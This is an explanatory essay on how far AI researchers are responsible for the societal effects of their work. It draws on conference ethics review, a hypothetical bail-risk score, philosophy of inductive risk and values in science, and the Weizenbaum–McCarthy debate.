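# Whether AI researchers should take up ethics, and how ethical concerns are weighed against technical progress

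## What is the dispute about?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far they must consider the effects of their work on society. The question is most pressing when research is used in *automated decision-making*, where a computer model makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, bail or a job interview. Some researchers hold that their job is to find out what works and that others should decide what to do with it. Others hold that anyone who builds such tools must ask who might get hurt, and must sometimes stop building them.

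Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues observed in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that few people contest the need to deal with AI's ethical problems, but that there is little consensus on what individual researchers, or the conferences that publish their work, should do. They were writing just after NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had begun in 2020 to require authors to discuss the consequences of their research.

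### Who the researchers are, and why conferences have power over them

AI researchers work in universities and in company laboratories such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft Research, and many move between the two. Unlike researchers in most sciences, they publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) cover machine learning in general. ACL, the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covers language technology, and CVPR covers computer vision.

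AI conferences have become enormous. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), and ICLR 2027 looks set to pass 60,000. Even ACL, a more specialised conference, went from 692 long-paper submissions in 2015 to 4,407 in 2024, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025). These conferences reject most submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%) in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions.

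An acceptance matters a great deal to a researcher's career, because universities look at these publications when they hire and promote, and companies recruit from the same pool of researchers. Semafor reported from NeurIPS in December 2023 that many PhD students had come hoping for a job at a company like Google or OpenAI, where pay could reach $500,000 a year.

So the conferences' rules are binding, although no law backs them. For 2027, ICLR will allow authors at most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. NeurIPS (2026) warns in its handbook that it may revoke the publication of authors who break its Code of Ethics, and may inform their home institutions. But these rules apply only to papers that are submitted. *Rejoinder* (2026), an article on reviewing at ICML, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other leading companies release much of their research as reports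 without waiting for peer review.

Peer review, the process for selecting papers, works in roughly the same way at all these conferences. At NeurIPS, authors submit an anonymous paper by a deadline. About three reviewers, also researchers, read it without knowing who wrote it and write assessments. The authors reply and then discuss the paper with the reviewers, who afterward confer among themselves. An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says this judgment "largely determines our program". The *program chairs*, who run the paper selection, make the final decisions.

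Peer review decisions are quite noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov and colleagues report that in each experiment, only about half of one committee's accepted papers also got past the other. An author with a borderline paper therefore has good reason to avoid annoying reviewers, including over ethics.

Since 2020, AI conferences have added several ethical checks to this process. A *broader impact statement* is a passage on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. A *paper checklist* is a form, submitted with the paper, in which authors answer set questions on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact. A reviewer who sees an ethical concern can raise an *ethics flag*, which sends the submission to *ethics review*, a second reading by people the conference picks to assess its ethics. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers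 can comment on a submission but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, however good the science. NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers that year.

### A model that scores defendants

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the disagreement, a county court uses a computer model to help with bail decisions. The model scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and the judge looks at the score before deciding whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

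Several people contributed to that score. A university researcher invented a training algorithm that makes predictions from tables of records somewhat more accurate. She tested it on standard benchmarks and never considered its use in courts. Her algorithm is a *general-purpose method*, a technique not designed for any particular use, and hospitals and banks use it too. Another group built the dataset by gathering ten years of arrest and court records and paying online workers to label the unclear entries, then published it. The records show who was arrested again, which is not quite the same as who offended again. A developer at a software company downloaded the algorithm and the dataset, trained the model and chose the score at which "high risk" begins. The court bought the product and wrote the rules for its use.

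Now suppose the model rates poor defendants as riskier than they are, and some of them sit in jail for months because of it. The court bears some responsibility, and most people would say the developer does too. It is much less clear whether the group that built the dataset does, and even less clear whether the inventor of the algorithm does, who may learn about the bail score only from the news.

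### Research ethics and downstream impact

Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* that some of the disagreement is confusion over the word "ethics". They sorted the duties it covers into three categories. Research integrity concerns reliable findings, which means not inventing data or cherry-picking examples, and being honest about a method's limits. Research process harms are those done during the research to the people whose data it uses, to the workers who label that data, or to bystanders, such as other drivers on a road where someone is testing a self-driving car. Downstream consequences come later, when other people apply the results.

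*Research ethics*, in the narrow sense, covers researchers' duties while they do the research, such as getting consent, protecting privacy, and ensuring fair pay for participants and data workers. *Downstream impact* is what happens to people and society when others use or build on published research. In the bail case, the group that built the dataset has duties of research ethics to the people in its records and to the workers who labelled those records. NeurIPS, for example, requires that such workers be paid at least the local minimum wage. The inventor, who only ran benchmarks, has few such duties. For both the group and the inventor, the defendant's jailing counts as downstream impact.

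Doing well on one count can even make the other worse. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of methods that protect the privacy of research subjects and so enable research that is later used to invade the privacy of others. The group with the court records might remove names and addresses so thoroughly that it can publish the files for anyone to use. The developer would then have the data needed for the bail score, despite never having been able to get the original records.

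Research ethics has institutions behind it. Research on human subjects usually needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that vets a study before it starts, and in the United States all federally funded research of this kind must have it. Prunkl and colleagues note that these boards look mainly at direct effects on the subjects and much less at what others may do with the findings. Researchers do argue about research ethics, but they argue about how far an accepted duty reaches. For instance, they disagree over whether a study of data already collected in the ordinary course of business counts as research on human subjects.

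Most of the dispute over ethics in AI research is about downstream impact, including whether researchers have any duty to consider it. Other people control how research is later used, and that use is hard to foresee. Ashurst and colleagues found little consensus on who is responsible for what. *Dual use*, the capacity of one piece of research to serve both beneficial and harmful ends, adds to the difficulty. It comes up constantly in machine learning because so many advances are general-purpose methods.

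### Five demands

People who say that researchers should "consider downstream impact" may be asking for very little or for a great deal. In rising order, the demands are these:

1. Think about the consequences. The inventor spends an afternoon asking who might want a better predictor, and whom they would use it on. Much of the Code of Ethics at NeurIPS stays at this level: researchers "should consider whether" others could use their technology to discriminate, for example, or to injure people.
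2. Disclose them. She puts what she thought of into the paper, the bad parts included.
3. Reduce them. The group with the dataset publishes it under a licence that rules out bail decisions. Computer security has long had a norm of this kind, by which researchers who find a flaw warn the people at risk and give them time to fix it before publishing. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it at first limited access to a language model that could have mass-produced deceptive or abusive text.
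4. Change the project. The developer gives up some accuracy for a model whose mistakes fall more evenly, or the dataset group stops predicting who will reoffend and studies which defendants miss their court dates for want of a reminder or a bus fare.
5. Drop it. A large group of scholars called in 2020 for the retraction of research that tried to predict criminality from people's appearance, on the ground that it rested on discredited ideas and would perpetuate injustice. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

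Researchers can think through a project's possible harms in an afternoon and disclose them in a paragraph. Reducing those harms can require them to share less, though they also regard openness as a duty. NeurIPS asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but it also asks authors to provide whatever others need to reproduce their results. Researchers who change or drop a project give up some or all of the result because of a guess about how strangers will use it.

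This is why people who agree at first often disagree later. Suppose the inventor and a colleague both think she should ask where her algorithm might be used and put the answer in her paper. The colleague then proposes that she keep the code from companies that sell to courts. She replies that hospitals need the code too, that she cannot tell who is downloading it, and that a legislature should decide what courts may buy. Neither opposes ethics, but an argument like theirs quickly goes wrong if one of them is defending an afternoon spent thinking about the algorithm's uses and the other takes this as a call to abandon the work.

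Ashurst and colleagues say that attention to downstream consequences is essential for certain types of research, but they warn against placing a disproportionate burden on researchers to make up for missing laws on deployed systems. They suggest that researchers' responsibility may grow with how close their work is to deployment and how far it opens up new applications. By that measure, the developer of the bail score would have much more responsibility than the inventor of a slightly better algorithm.

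### The main positions

*Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2023) describes two camps. The "atomists" see themselves as puzzle solvers. They hold that scientists establish facts and policy-makers decide what to do about them. This view is associated with the *value-free ideal*, the idea that moral and political values should play no part in the core of scientific reasoning.

"Holists" see themselves as stewards on behalf of society. They think that facts and values cannot be separated, and that people with technical knowledge have a duty to warn the public and protect vulnerable people, if necessary by limiting what other researchers do. Philosophers who reject the value-free ideal often appeal to *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from accepting a false result or rejecting a true one.

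Greene and his co-authors concede that the scheme may oversimplify, and they place themselves at three different points along it. Many positions fit neither camp well. Dent (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that researchers are obliged to consider the impact of the applications they work on, and that guidelines can reduce the harm even where the ethics is not clear-cut. His wording applies more clearly to the developer of the bail score than to the inventor.

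Others agree that somebody must weigh the consequences but doubt that AI researchers are the right people to do it. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, a NeurIPS workshop held in December 2020 amid a quarrel over the new ethics review, recorded both this worry and the opposite view, that the new requirements were a crucial first step.

The *replaceability argument* is the claim that refusing a piece of work changes little because someone else will do it. A person can accept this argument and still think the work does real and serious harm.

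Others accept the duty but doubt the measures meant to make researchers meet it. They expect compulsory statements to fill up with *boilerplate*, standard wording that meets a requirement without addressing the particular work. Prunkl and colleagues, who also saw possible benefits, listed the risk that researchers would come to treat ethics as a box to tick. Evidence could settle this disagreement because it is about a matter of fact, but counting good and bad statements can't show what a researcher owes. Someone may believe that the inventor owes those defendants a good deal, and also that a compulsory paragraph at the end of her paper will do nothing for them.

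## Can technical AI research be neutral about values?

AI researchers who call their work neutral have a serious argument. A proof that a training algorithm will settle on an answer holds whether a children's hospital or a secret police force runs the algorithm, and it includes no value judgment about either. On this view, values enter when someone decides to use the algorithm on patients or on dissidents, and they are the values of whoever makes that decision.

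### The case for keeping values out

The philosopher Heather Douglas, a leading critic of the value-free ideal, describes it in *Values in Science* as a rule about one step of research, judging what the evidence supports. At that step, scientists may use only standards internal to science, such as consistency, scope and simplicity. Moral and social values may still decide which projects they take up and which experiments they refuse to run. A researcher may choose to work on cancer scans because her father died of cancer, but she would break the rule if her hopes for the scanner made her judge its performance more generously.

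The best reason for the rule is that it helps people with opposing views trust the same results. A prosecutor and a public defender may disagree about everything to do with prisons, but both can use an error rate if they believe nobody skewed it to favor one side. Once they suspect that a laboratory's politics influenced the figure, each will want a laboratory that shares their own views. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, add that scientists who disagree about evidence share the goal of finding the truth, which can eventually bring them to agree. People who disagree about social values may have no such shared goal.

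The physicist Percy Bridgman defended neutrality just after the atomic bomb. In "Scientists and Social Responsibility" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1948), he objected to the growing demand that scientists answer for the uses of their discoveries. He thought that science needs complete intellectual freedom and that "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable" (quoted in Jalloh, *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, 2024). He put it more bluntly in *Time* magazine that year: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

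Bridgman did think that consequences mattered. He wrote in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science* (1957) that technology gives people more power over their surroundings and each other, and that "it is up to us whether the use shall be beneficent or harmful". The "us" seems to refer to people in general, not physicists in particular.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory, felt the guilt that Bridgman refused. But in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he held that a scientist's true responsibility is to "the integrity and vigor of his science". He argued that no scientist can work out what a line of research will do for humanity, except that sound research will produce knowledge. The inventor of the general-purpose algorithm in the bail case could make the same argument.

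Bridgman's own conduct did not fully fit his essay. Jalloh has gathered evidence that Bridgman measured how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure, work that helped in the design of the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. In March 1946 he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the coming nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll. He worried less that the tests would make the ocean explode, which would hardly matter to "a world of dead men", than about what might happen if they did not. If the public later learned that the argument for the ocean's safety had been weak, people might turn on science and end its freedom.

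Jalloh thinks Bridgman's position is consistent: scientists may weigh such dangers as citizens, or to protect science, but the weighing is not part of science. The letter makes that distinction hard to see, however, because whether the argument about the ocean was good enough surely depended on what would happen if it was wrong.

### "Mathematically incapable of bias"

In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science, attacked the new ethics rules at NeurIPS in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (Domingos, 2020). He based his attack on a stronger technical claim about AI. He wrote that algorithms were taking over decisions from biased humans, and that these algorithms were "mathematically incapable of bias".

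Domingos had described the algorithms as formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status" and are no more racist or sexist than y = ax + b. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, that if x is biased, then ax + b is biased too.

Suppose a bail score is the number of past arrests plus two. One man has three arrests and scores 5. Another man did the same things in a suburb where the police seldom patrol, so he has one arrest and scores 3. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the first man is more likely to go to jail because of where he lives.

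A commenter on the post gave the real example of a system for rating PhD applicants at the University of Texas. It sorted applicants' previous universities into "elite", "good" and "other", based on a survey of the computer science faculty. The calculations that followed may well have been correct, but they relied on the faculty's judgments of those universities.

Much of this dispute comes from the word "algorithm", which, as other commenters pointed out, can mean either the procedure that trains a model or the trained model itself. It makes little sense to call the procedure fair or unfair before anyone has given it data, but the trained model carries over whatever was in the data. So in the bail case, Domingos is roughly right about the inventor's training procedure and wrong about the score that reaches the judge. The score is what matters here because he was writing about decisions.

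Gelman does think Domingos is half right. The same score can favour a group in one setting and hurt it in another, and people who try to correct the score can make things worse because they rarely know how large the bias is. A developer who knew that heavy policing had added exactly two arrests to the first man's record could subtract them.

### The argument from inductive risk

Even perfect records would leave the developer with a decision that no data can make. The argument for this is much older than machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set it out in six pages, and it goes like this:

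1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner argued that people need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He found that ordinary statistics involves the same judgment about how much evidence is enough. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts about a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none. Statisticians had settled on the 5%, 1% and 0.3% levels by custom rather than from theory.

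Suppose 1,000 defendants come before the court in a year, and 200 of them would reoffend if released. The developer of the bail score can set the cutoff for "high risk" lower (setting A) or higher (setting B). For simplicity, we assume the judge detains everyone who scores above the cutoff.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have reoffended | 150 | 120 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 150 | 60 |
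| Released, reoffended | 50 | 80 |
| Released, did not reoffend | 650 | 740 |
| Correct decisions | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |
| Total cost of mistakes | 150 + 50r | 60 + 80r |

The last row is based on two kinds of mistake, needless detentions and missed reoffences. If a needless detention has a weight of 1 and a missed reoffence has a weight of r, the weighted total is 150 + 50r for setting A and 60 + 80r for setting B. The totals are equal when r = 3.

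By moving from B to A, the court jails 30 more people who would have reoffended and 90 more who would not have, which is three needless detentions for each reoffence it prevents. Anyone who thinks a reoffence is more than three times as bad as a needless detention should want A, and anyone who thinks it is less bad than that should want B.

B makes fewer mistakes, but whether we should use it depends on a value judgment. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so a developer who chooses by accuracy has set r at 1. This treats a burglary the court could have prevented as exactly as bad as months in jail for someone harmless. A person could defend that number, and someone else could choose B because they think r is 2, or a tenth, but maximising accuracy does not avoid the choice of r.

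The same choice comes up if the model gives each defendant a probability p of reoffending. If a missed reoffence is r times as bad as a needless detention, and only these two mistakes count, the expected harm is p × r for release and 1 − p for detention. Detention has the lower expected harm when p × r is greater than 1 − p, so when p > 1/(1 + r). With r = 1, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50%. With r = 3, the threshold drops to 25%. If the court thinks a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed reoffence, r is 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 91%.

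Accuracy also doesn't determine who bears the mistakes. Suppose the defendants come from two districts, one with 550 defendants, 150 of whom would reoffend, and the other with 450, 50 of whom would. Under setting B, the model catches 60% of the would-be reoffenders in each district and wrongly flags 7.5% of everyone else, which sounds fair. It flags 90 people correctly and 30 wrongly in the first district, and 30 correctly and 30 wrongly in the second. A defendant labeled "high risk" therefore has a 75% chance of reoffending in the first district and a 50% chance in the second.

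If the developer moves the lines until the label means the same thing in both districts, the error rates will differ between them. A commenter on Gelman's post quoted research on this conflict, which is central to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used. Mathematicians can prove that no score meets both standards of fairness except in trivial cases, but they can't prove which standard a court should give up.

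### Could researchers just report probabilities?

The obvious solution is to leave r to someone else. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. He concluded that scientists should therefore stop accepting hypotheses, and instead work out how probable they are and let other people act on the answer.

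Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine. Tests make it likely, though not certain, that the batch contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet treating a pet monkey but not for a doctor treating a child. If a scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict won't suit one of them, whereas giving them both the probability lets each decide. Jeffrey thought the case was even clearer for a scientific law, because people will use it in so many ways that there is no single answer to how serious a mistake would be.

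This is good advice for the developer of the bail score. The company could sell the court a probability for each defendant, along with the table above, and let the judges or the legislature choose r, since they have a better claim to that decision than a software company does.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. He also acknowledged that his view would be hard to put into practice and does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

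Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gave Jeffrey a more practical answer. Douglas argued first that people believe what scientists affirm and act on it, so scientists who ignore the predictable results of a mistake are claiming a moral exemption that nobody else gets. A careful follower of Jeffrey could accept this and go on reporting probabilities. It is harder for them to answer Douglas's second argument, that scientists make many uncertain choices before they have any result to report, and people who see only the result cannot weigh the risks in those choices.

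Her cases come from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In one study, researchers gave rats different doses for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Experts evaluated the slides from the female rats three times over 12 years and disagreed about some of them. Calling a borderline growth cancer may lead to needless regulation, while calling it harmless may put people's health at risk. Researchers could normally hide which dose each slide came from, but here the higher doses had damaged the livers in other ways, so experts could tell.

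The next dispute was over whether a low enough dose is safe. At the lowest dose, the rats had no significant increase in tumours. But each dose was tested on only 50 female rats, too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals, and a risk that small matters when regulators must protect millions of people. Some scientists assumed there was a safe threshold and others did not. Countries that assumed one allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

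The bail score has a similar history. The group that built the dataset paid workers to label unclear entries. Suppose that out of every 1,000 past defendants, police arrested 200 again, and that 40 of those arrests ended without a charge. The average risk in the data is 20% if the group counts those 40 people as reoffenders and 16% if it doesn't. Counting them will overstate the danger from some innocent people, while leaving them out will miss some who did commit crimes. When the model gives a defendant a 30% risk, that figure already reflects the group's choice, and the judge can't undo it by picking a different r. The group could publish both versions, but it could hardly do so for every such choice it made.

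Uygun Tunç and Tunç think this argument proves much less than Rudner and Douglas suppose. They argue that the possibility of error, which everyone already accepts, does not mean that scientists need moral values to decide when they have enough evidence. A significance test shows only whether one set of data contains a real signal. Before scientists accept a theory, they check it by many methods and rule out the alternatives. And if social values did set the threshold for enough evidence, scientists would need a further standard for choosing among those values.

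That is a strong defence of science that has time to wait. A company that wants to release a bail score by the spring will not spend twenty years ruling out alternatives. Uygun Tunç and Tunç accept that a limited version of the argument may be a real problem in policy advice and perhaps in research done quickly, and a risk score for courts resembles both.

They also point out that a researcher can fix the threshold in advance, so that it isn't arbitrarily moved to suit the result. This safeguard helps, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Even the conventions of whole fields seem to depend partly on practical consequences. Douglas notes that high-energy physicists can demand extremely strong evidence because waiting for it does little harm. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), a reply to another defender of the value-free ideal, Hicks, Magnus and Wright make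 the general point that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

### Does the argument reach a convergence proof?

Proofs are the hardest case for Rudner's argument. One example is a standard result about gradient descent, which trains models by taking repeated small steps downhill on some measure of error. If the measure is bowl-shaped and its slope does not change too sharply, then after k steps of a small enough size s, the error is within D²/(2sk) of its lowest possible value, where D is the distance from the starting point to the bottom of the bowl. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound.

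There is no r in that formula. Anyone with the training can check the proof, and once enough people have, there is hardly any risk of a mistake left to weigh.

Douglas accepts this limit. She writes that there is little to gain from considering the consequences of a mistake when a scientist has virtually no chance of making one. She also exempts research whose errors would affect nobody outside the field, such as work on the properties of atom beams. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review of her later book in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that she allows value-free science in certain circumstances. That seems more like a strength, because her argument would be much easier to dismiss if it treated a theorem the same way as a bail score.

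Inductive risk also concerns only the consequences of being wrong. The inventor's algorithm may work exactly as her paper describes and still help a court to jail people who should be at home. Whether she bears any responsibility for that does not depend on the chance that her theorem is false.

Still, few machine learning papers contain only a proof. Someone also chose the measure of error that gradient descent minimises. If that measure counts every mistake equally, a theorem showing that gradient descent steadily reduces the error guarantees progress toward a model that suits people who think all mistakes are equally bad. Other theorems guarantee good predictions on new cases if those cases resemble the old ones. Even if such a theorem is certain, a court that relies on it is guessing that next year's defendants will resemble last year's, and so takes an inductive risk.

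The inventor's benchmark results fall somewhere in between. She reports that her algorithm is slightly more accurate than its rivals, but she might be wrong, perhaps because she had a lucky run. If so, other researchers would most likely waste some time. A hospital might also replace a better model with hers, but she could not easily have foreseen which hospital or how the change would harm its patients. Douglas leaves cases like this, where the science will probably be useful but the harm from error is hard to foresee, to be debated one by one. The duty to weigh mistakes is much clearer for the people who label court records, and clearest for the developer who sets the cutoff.

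Theorists disagree about whether their work has ethical consequences. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements that authors wrote for NeurIPS 2020. In 27 of them (9%), authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30 or so (10%), authors called their work theoretical but named possible or indirect consequences, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information. These statements are evidence of what authors were willing to write, and the first group may have been right about their own papers.

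### Do artefacts have politics?

The political theorist Langdon Winner made a different argument against neutrality in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which Nanayakkara and colleagues place among the foundations of research on values in technology. Winner argued that a technical design can settle who gains and loses power, even if nobody meant it to. One of his examples was a tomato-picking machine developed by researchers at the University of California. It was expensive and suited large farms. Many small growers went out of business and many farm workers lost their jobs, although nobody had plotted against them. He also argued that some technologies need a particular kind of politics. A state with atomic bombs, for instance, needs a strict chain of command to control them.

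The tomato machine had these effects while working as its inventors intended. Winner's argument can therefore apply to general-purpose methods that the argument from inductive risk does not cover. For example, a training method that works only on thousands of chips favours whoever can afford them, even if every theorem about the method is true.

A commenter on Gelman's post argued that some image software will do worse on some faces than on others even if its training data are perfectly diverse. The software relies on finding edges, so it works best on pictures with strong contrasts, and camera makers spent decades adjusting film and sensors to reproduce white skin well. If the commenter is right, the distinction between a neutral procedure and a biased model is less clear, because the bias comes partly from the choice of method.

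A defender of neutrality can reply that the harm came from how farms were owned, not from the machine. A growers' cooperative might have used the same machine to spare everyone some back pain. That is a fair point about machines in general, but the researchers were building for the farms that existed. The reply gets weaker the more closely a design fits a known setting, because its effects are then easier to predict.

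Winner's position leads easily to the claim that "everything is political", to which defenders of neutrality have a good objection. If the claim applies equally to a convergence proof and a bail score, it does not help anyone decide what to do about either, or help a researcher choose a measure of error.

Rudner called three arguments that science is not value-neutral "utterly too frail": having a science at all involves a value judgment, scientists choose their problems by their values, and scientists are human and cannot set their feelings aside. His opponents could accept the first two and reply that such decisions come before the science begins. They could also accept the third and reply that scientists should try harder. Rudner meant his own argument to avoid these replies by focusing on a decision that scientists must make when they draw a conclusion.

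Douglas turns that into guidance by separating two uses of values. Values may help a scientist decide whether the evidence is strong enough, given the consequences of a mistake, but they must not count as evidence themselves. A developer who thinks that courts jail too many people may argue for a low r, and so for setting B, which is a moral position that others can dispute. But the same developer must not report that setting A catches 130 reoffenders when it catches 150, because that would be a lie.

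These uses can be hard to tell apart from outside, since people are often unclear about their own reasons. Douglas suggests watching what researchers do when new evidence comes in. If better data remove most of the uncertainty and a researcher's conclusion does not change, then either the researcher cares about only one kind of mistake or was treating a preference for the answer as evidence for it. She thinks others should stop relying on that researcher in either case.

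None of this settles whose values should set r. Some philosophers want scientists to adopt the right values, but a developer in one town and a judge in another may disagree about which values are right, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç are right that more data will not end the argument. Rudner thought that science would eventually need a science of ethics, a huge task that he expected to be barely under way for generations. As a more modest first step, he proposed that scientists be aware of the value judgments they make and become "precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made". For example, the manual for the bail score could say that the cut-off treats a missed reoffence as exactly as bad as a needless detention. A judge who disagrees would at least know to ask for a different cut-off.

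## Are researchers responsible for what others do with their work?

A judge may know exactly how a developer chose the cut-off for a score and still think that nobody should have built the score. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that several projects in his own field should not be built. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can, and that researchers should refuse to work on such projects. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, answered with a hostile review called "An Unreasonable Book".

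### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with programs like it, which appalled him.

Joseph Weizenbaum wanted researchers to reject two kinds of work. The first was work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to computers. He included any plan to give a computer a job that depends on respect and love between people, such as therapy. The second was work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", unless it met a pressing human need. His example was automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was then paying for. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews list his reasons: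 it might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and machines could use it to monitor telephones.

McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a therapy program if it cured people. He expected people to find many good uses for speech recognition once it worked and got cheaper, and he pointed out that nobody had invented the telephone by going through a list of known problems. He worried more about what would happen if people took the book seriously. Moralising that is "both vehement and vague", he wrote, "invites authoritarian abuse". If research can be stopped because it is obscene, some official will have to decide what counts as obscene.

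Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, a harm that would occur even if the program worked perfectly. He denied that officials, or anyone else, need experts to tell them what is right. He wanted people to discuss dangerous views, including his own, rather than suppress them.

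McCarthy also accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the Defense Department paid for speech recognition to listen to phone calls, and called the claim "biased, baseless, false". Weizenbaum replied that he had never said so. He had said that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward an automated battlefield, and that large organisations would use speech recognition for snooping once they had it. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through cable and telex messages leaving the country. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet understand them. His prediction did not depend on the sponsor's motives, which McCarthy was defending.

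McCarthy was right about the test of disgust. Scientists later connected computers to the brains of monkeys, and this research led to implants that let some paralysed people type or move a cursor. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, thinks Weizenbaum argued eloquently for moral limits on science but less convincingly for where to put them. Weizenbaum's second test holds up better. But almost any important invention has side effects that are irreversible and partly unforeseeable, so the test depends almost entirely on whether people need the invention.

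### Can anyone foresee the harm?

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg doubted that Weizenbaum or anyone else could tell in advance which inventions would be dangerous. In his review of the book, Lederberg (1976) wrote that people could still argue about whether Gutenberg and Faraday had done more good than harm. He agreed that speech-recognition machines might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but added that they might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words.

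Speech recognition now lets phones take dictation and spy agencies turn calls into searchable text. ZNetwork's *The Computers Are Listening* describes how secretive NSA officials have been about this ability and how widely they use it, so outsiders cannot tell how many innocent people it affects. A researcher who had thought carefully about speech recognition in 1976 would have predicted the main harm and the main benefit, but would not have known which would be larger.

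The best version of the argument from foreseeability is that researchers can imagine many uses for their work but cannot weigh them, and that a duty to act on guesses would stop good work as often as bad. The argument is much weaker when somebody has already used the technology in the way at issue. The developer of a bail score can't claim to be surprised that a court uses it for bail. Jackson and Scott (2026) argue in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* that no author in this century can plausibly be unaware that soldiers and police use facial recognition, though they accept that authors can't anticipate every bad use.

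Researchers also make predictions all the time when the predictions are flattering. Jackson and Scott use the term "sidepromising" for one version of this, developing a harmful technology while presenting it as good because of benefits it might one day bring. Their main example is search and rescue, a phrase they found in 155 papers from a leading robotics conference over twenty years, and in about 192 from a conference on human-robot interaction. Some of the robots are for rescue, such as one with a conveyor belt that pulls an unconscious person inside it. But many of the papers cover only the search, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone hiding from it. One dataset for training rescue drones includes pictures of people running, or apparently hiding under cars.

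An author who predicts that a drone will save hikers can't consistently say that its uses are unknowable. That is a good argument, but Jackson and Scott's evidence that the practice is widespread is thin. They counted 155 papers in twenty years that contain a phrase, including some that mention rescue only in passing, and a large robotics conference publishes far more papers than that over the same period. They chose their examples for being striking. They also note that drones have helped rescue roughly as many people in total as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone. This comparison shows how drones have been used, but not how much the rescue papers contributed to the strikes.

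Jackson and Scott blame incentives more than dishonesty. A robotics researcher may need money from the military and approval from civilian reviewers, and saying that a robot will be useful for search and rescue helps with both. One of their remedies is to make authors back up such claims later. The authors would have eight years to cite a case in which the robot was useful for search and rescue, or the publisher would remove the claim or add a note that it had not come true. Jackson and Scott don't report that anyone has tried this, and many authors could leave the field within eight years.

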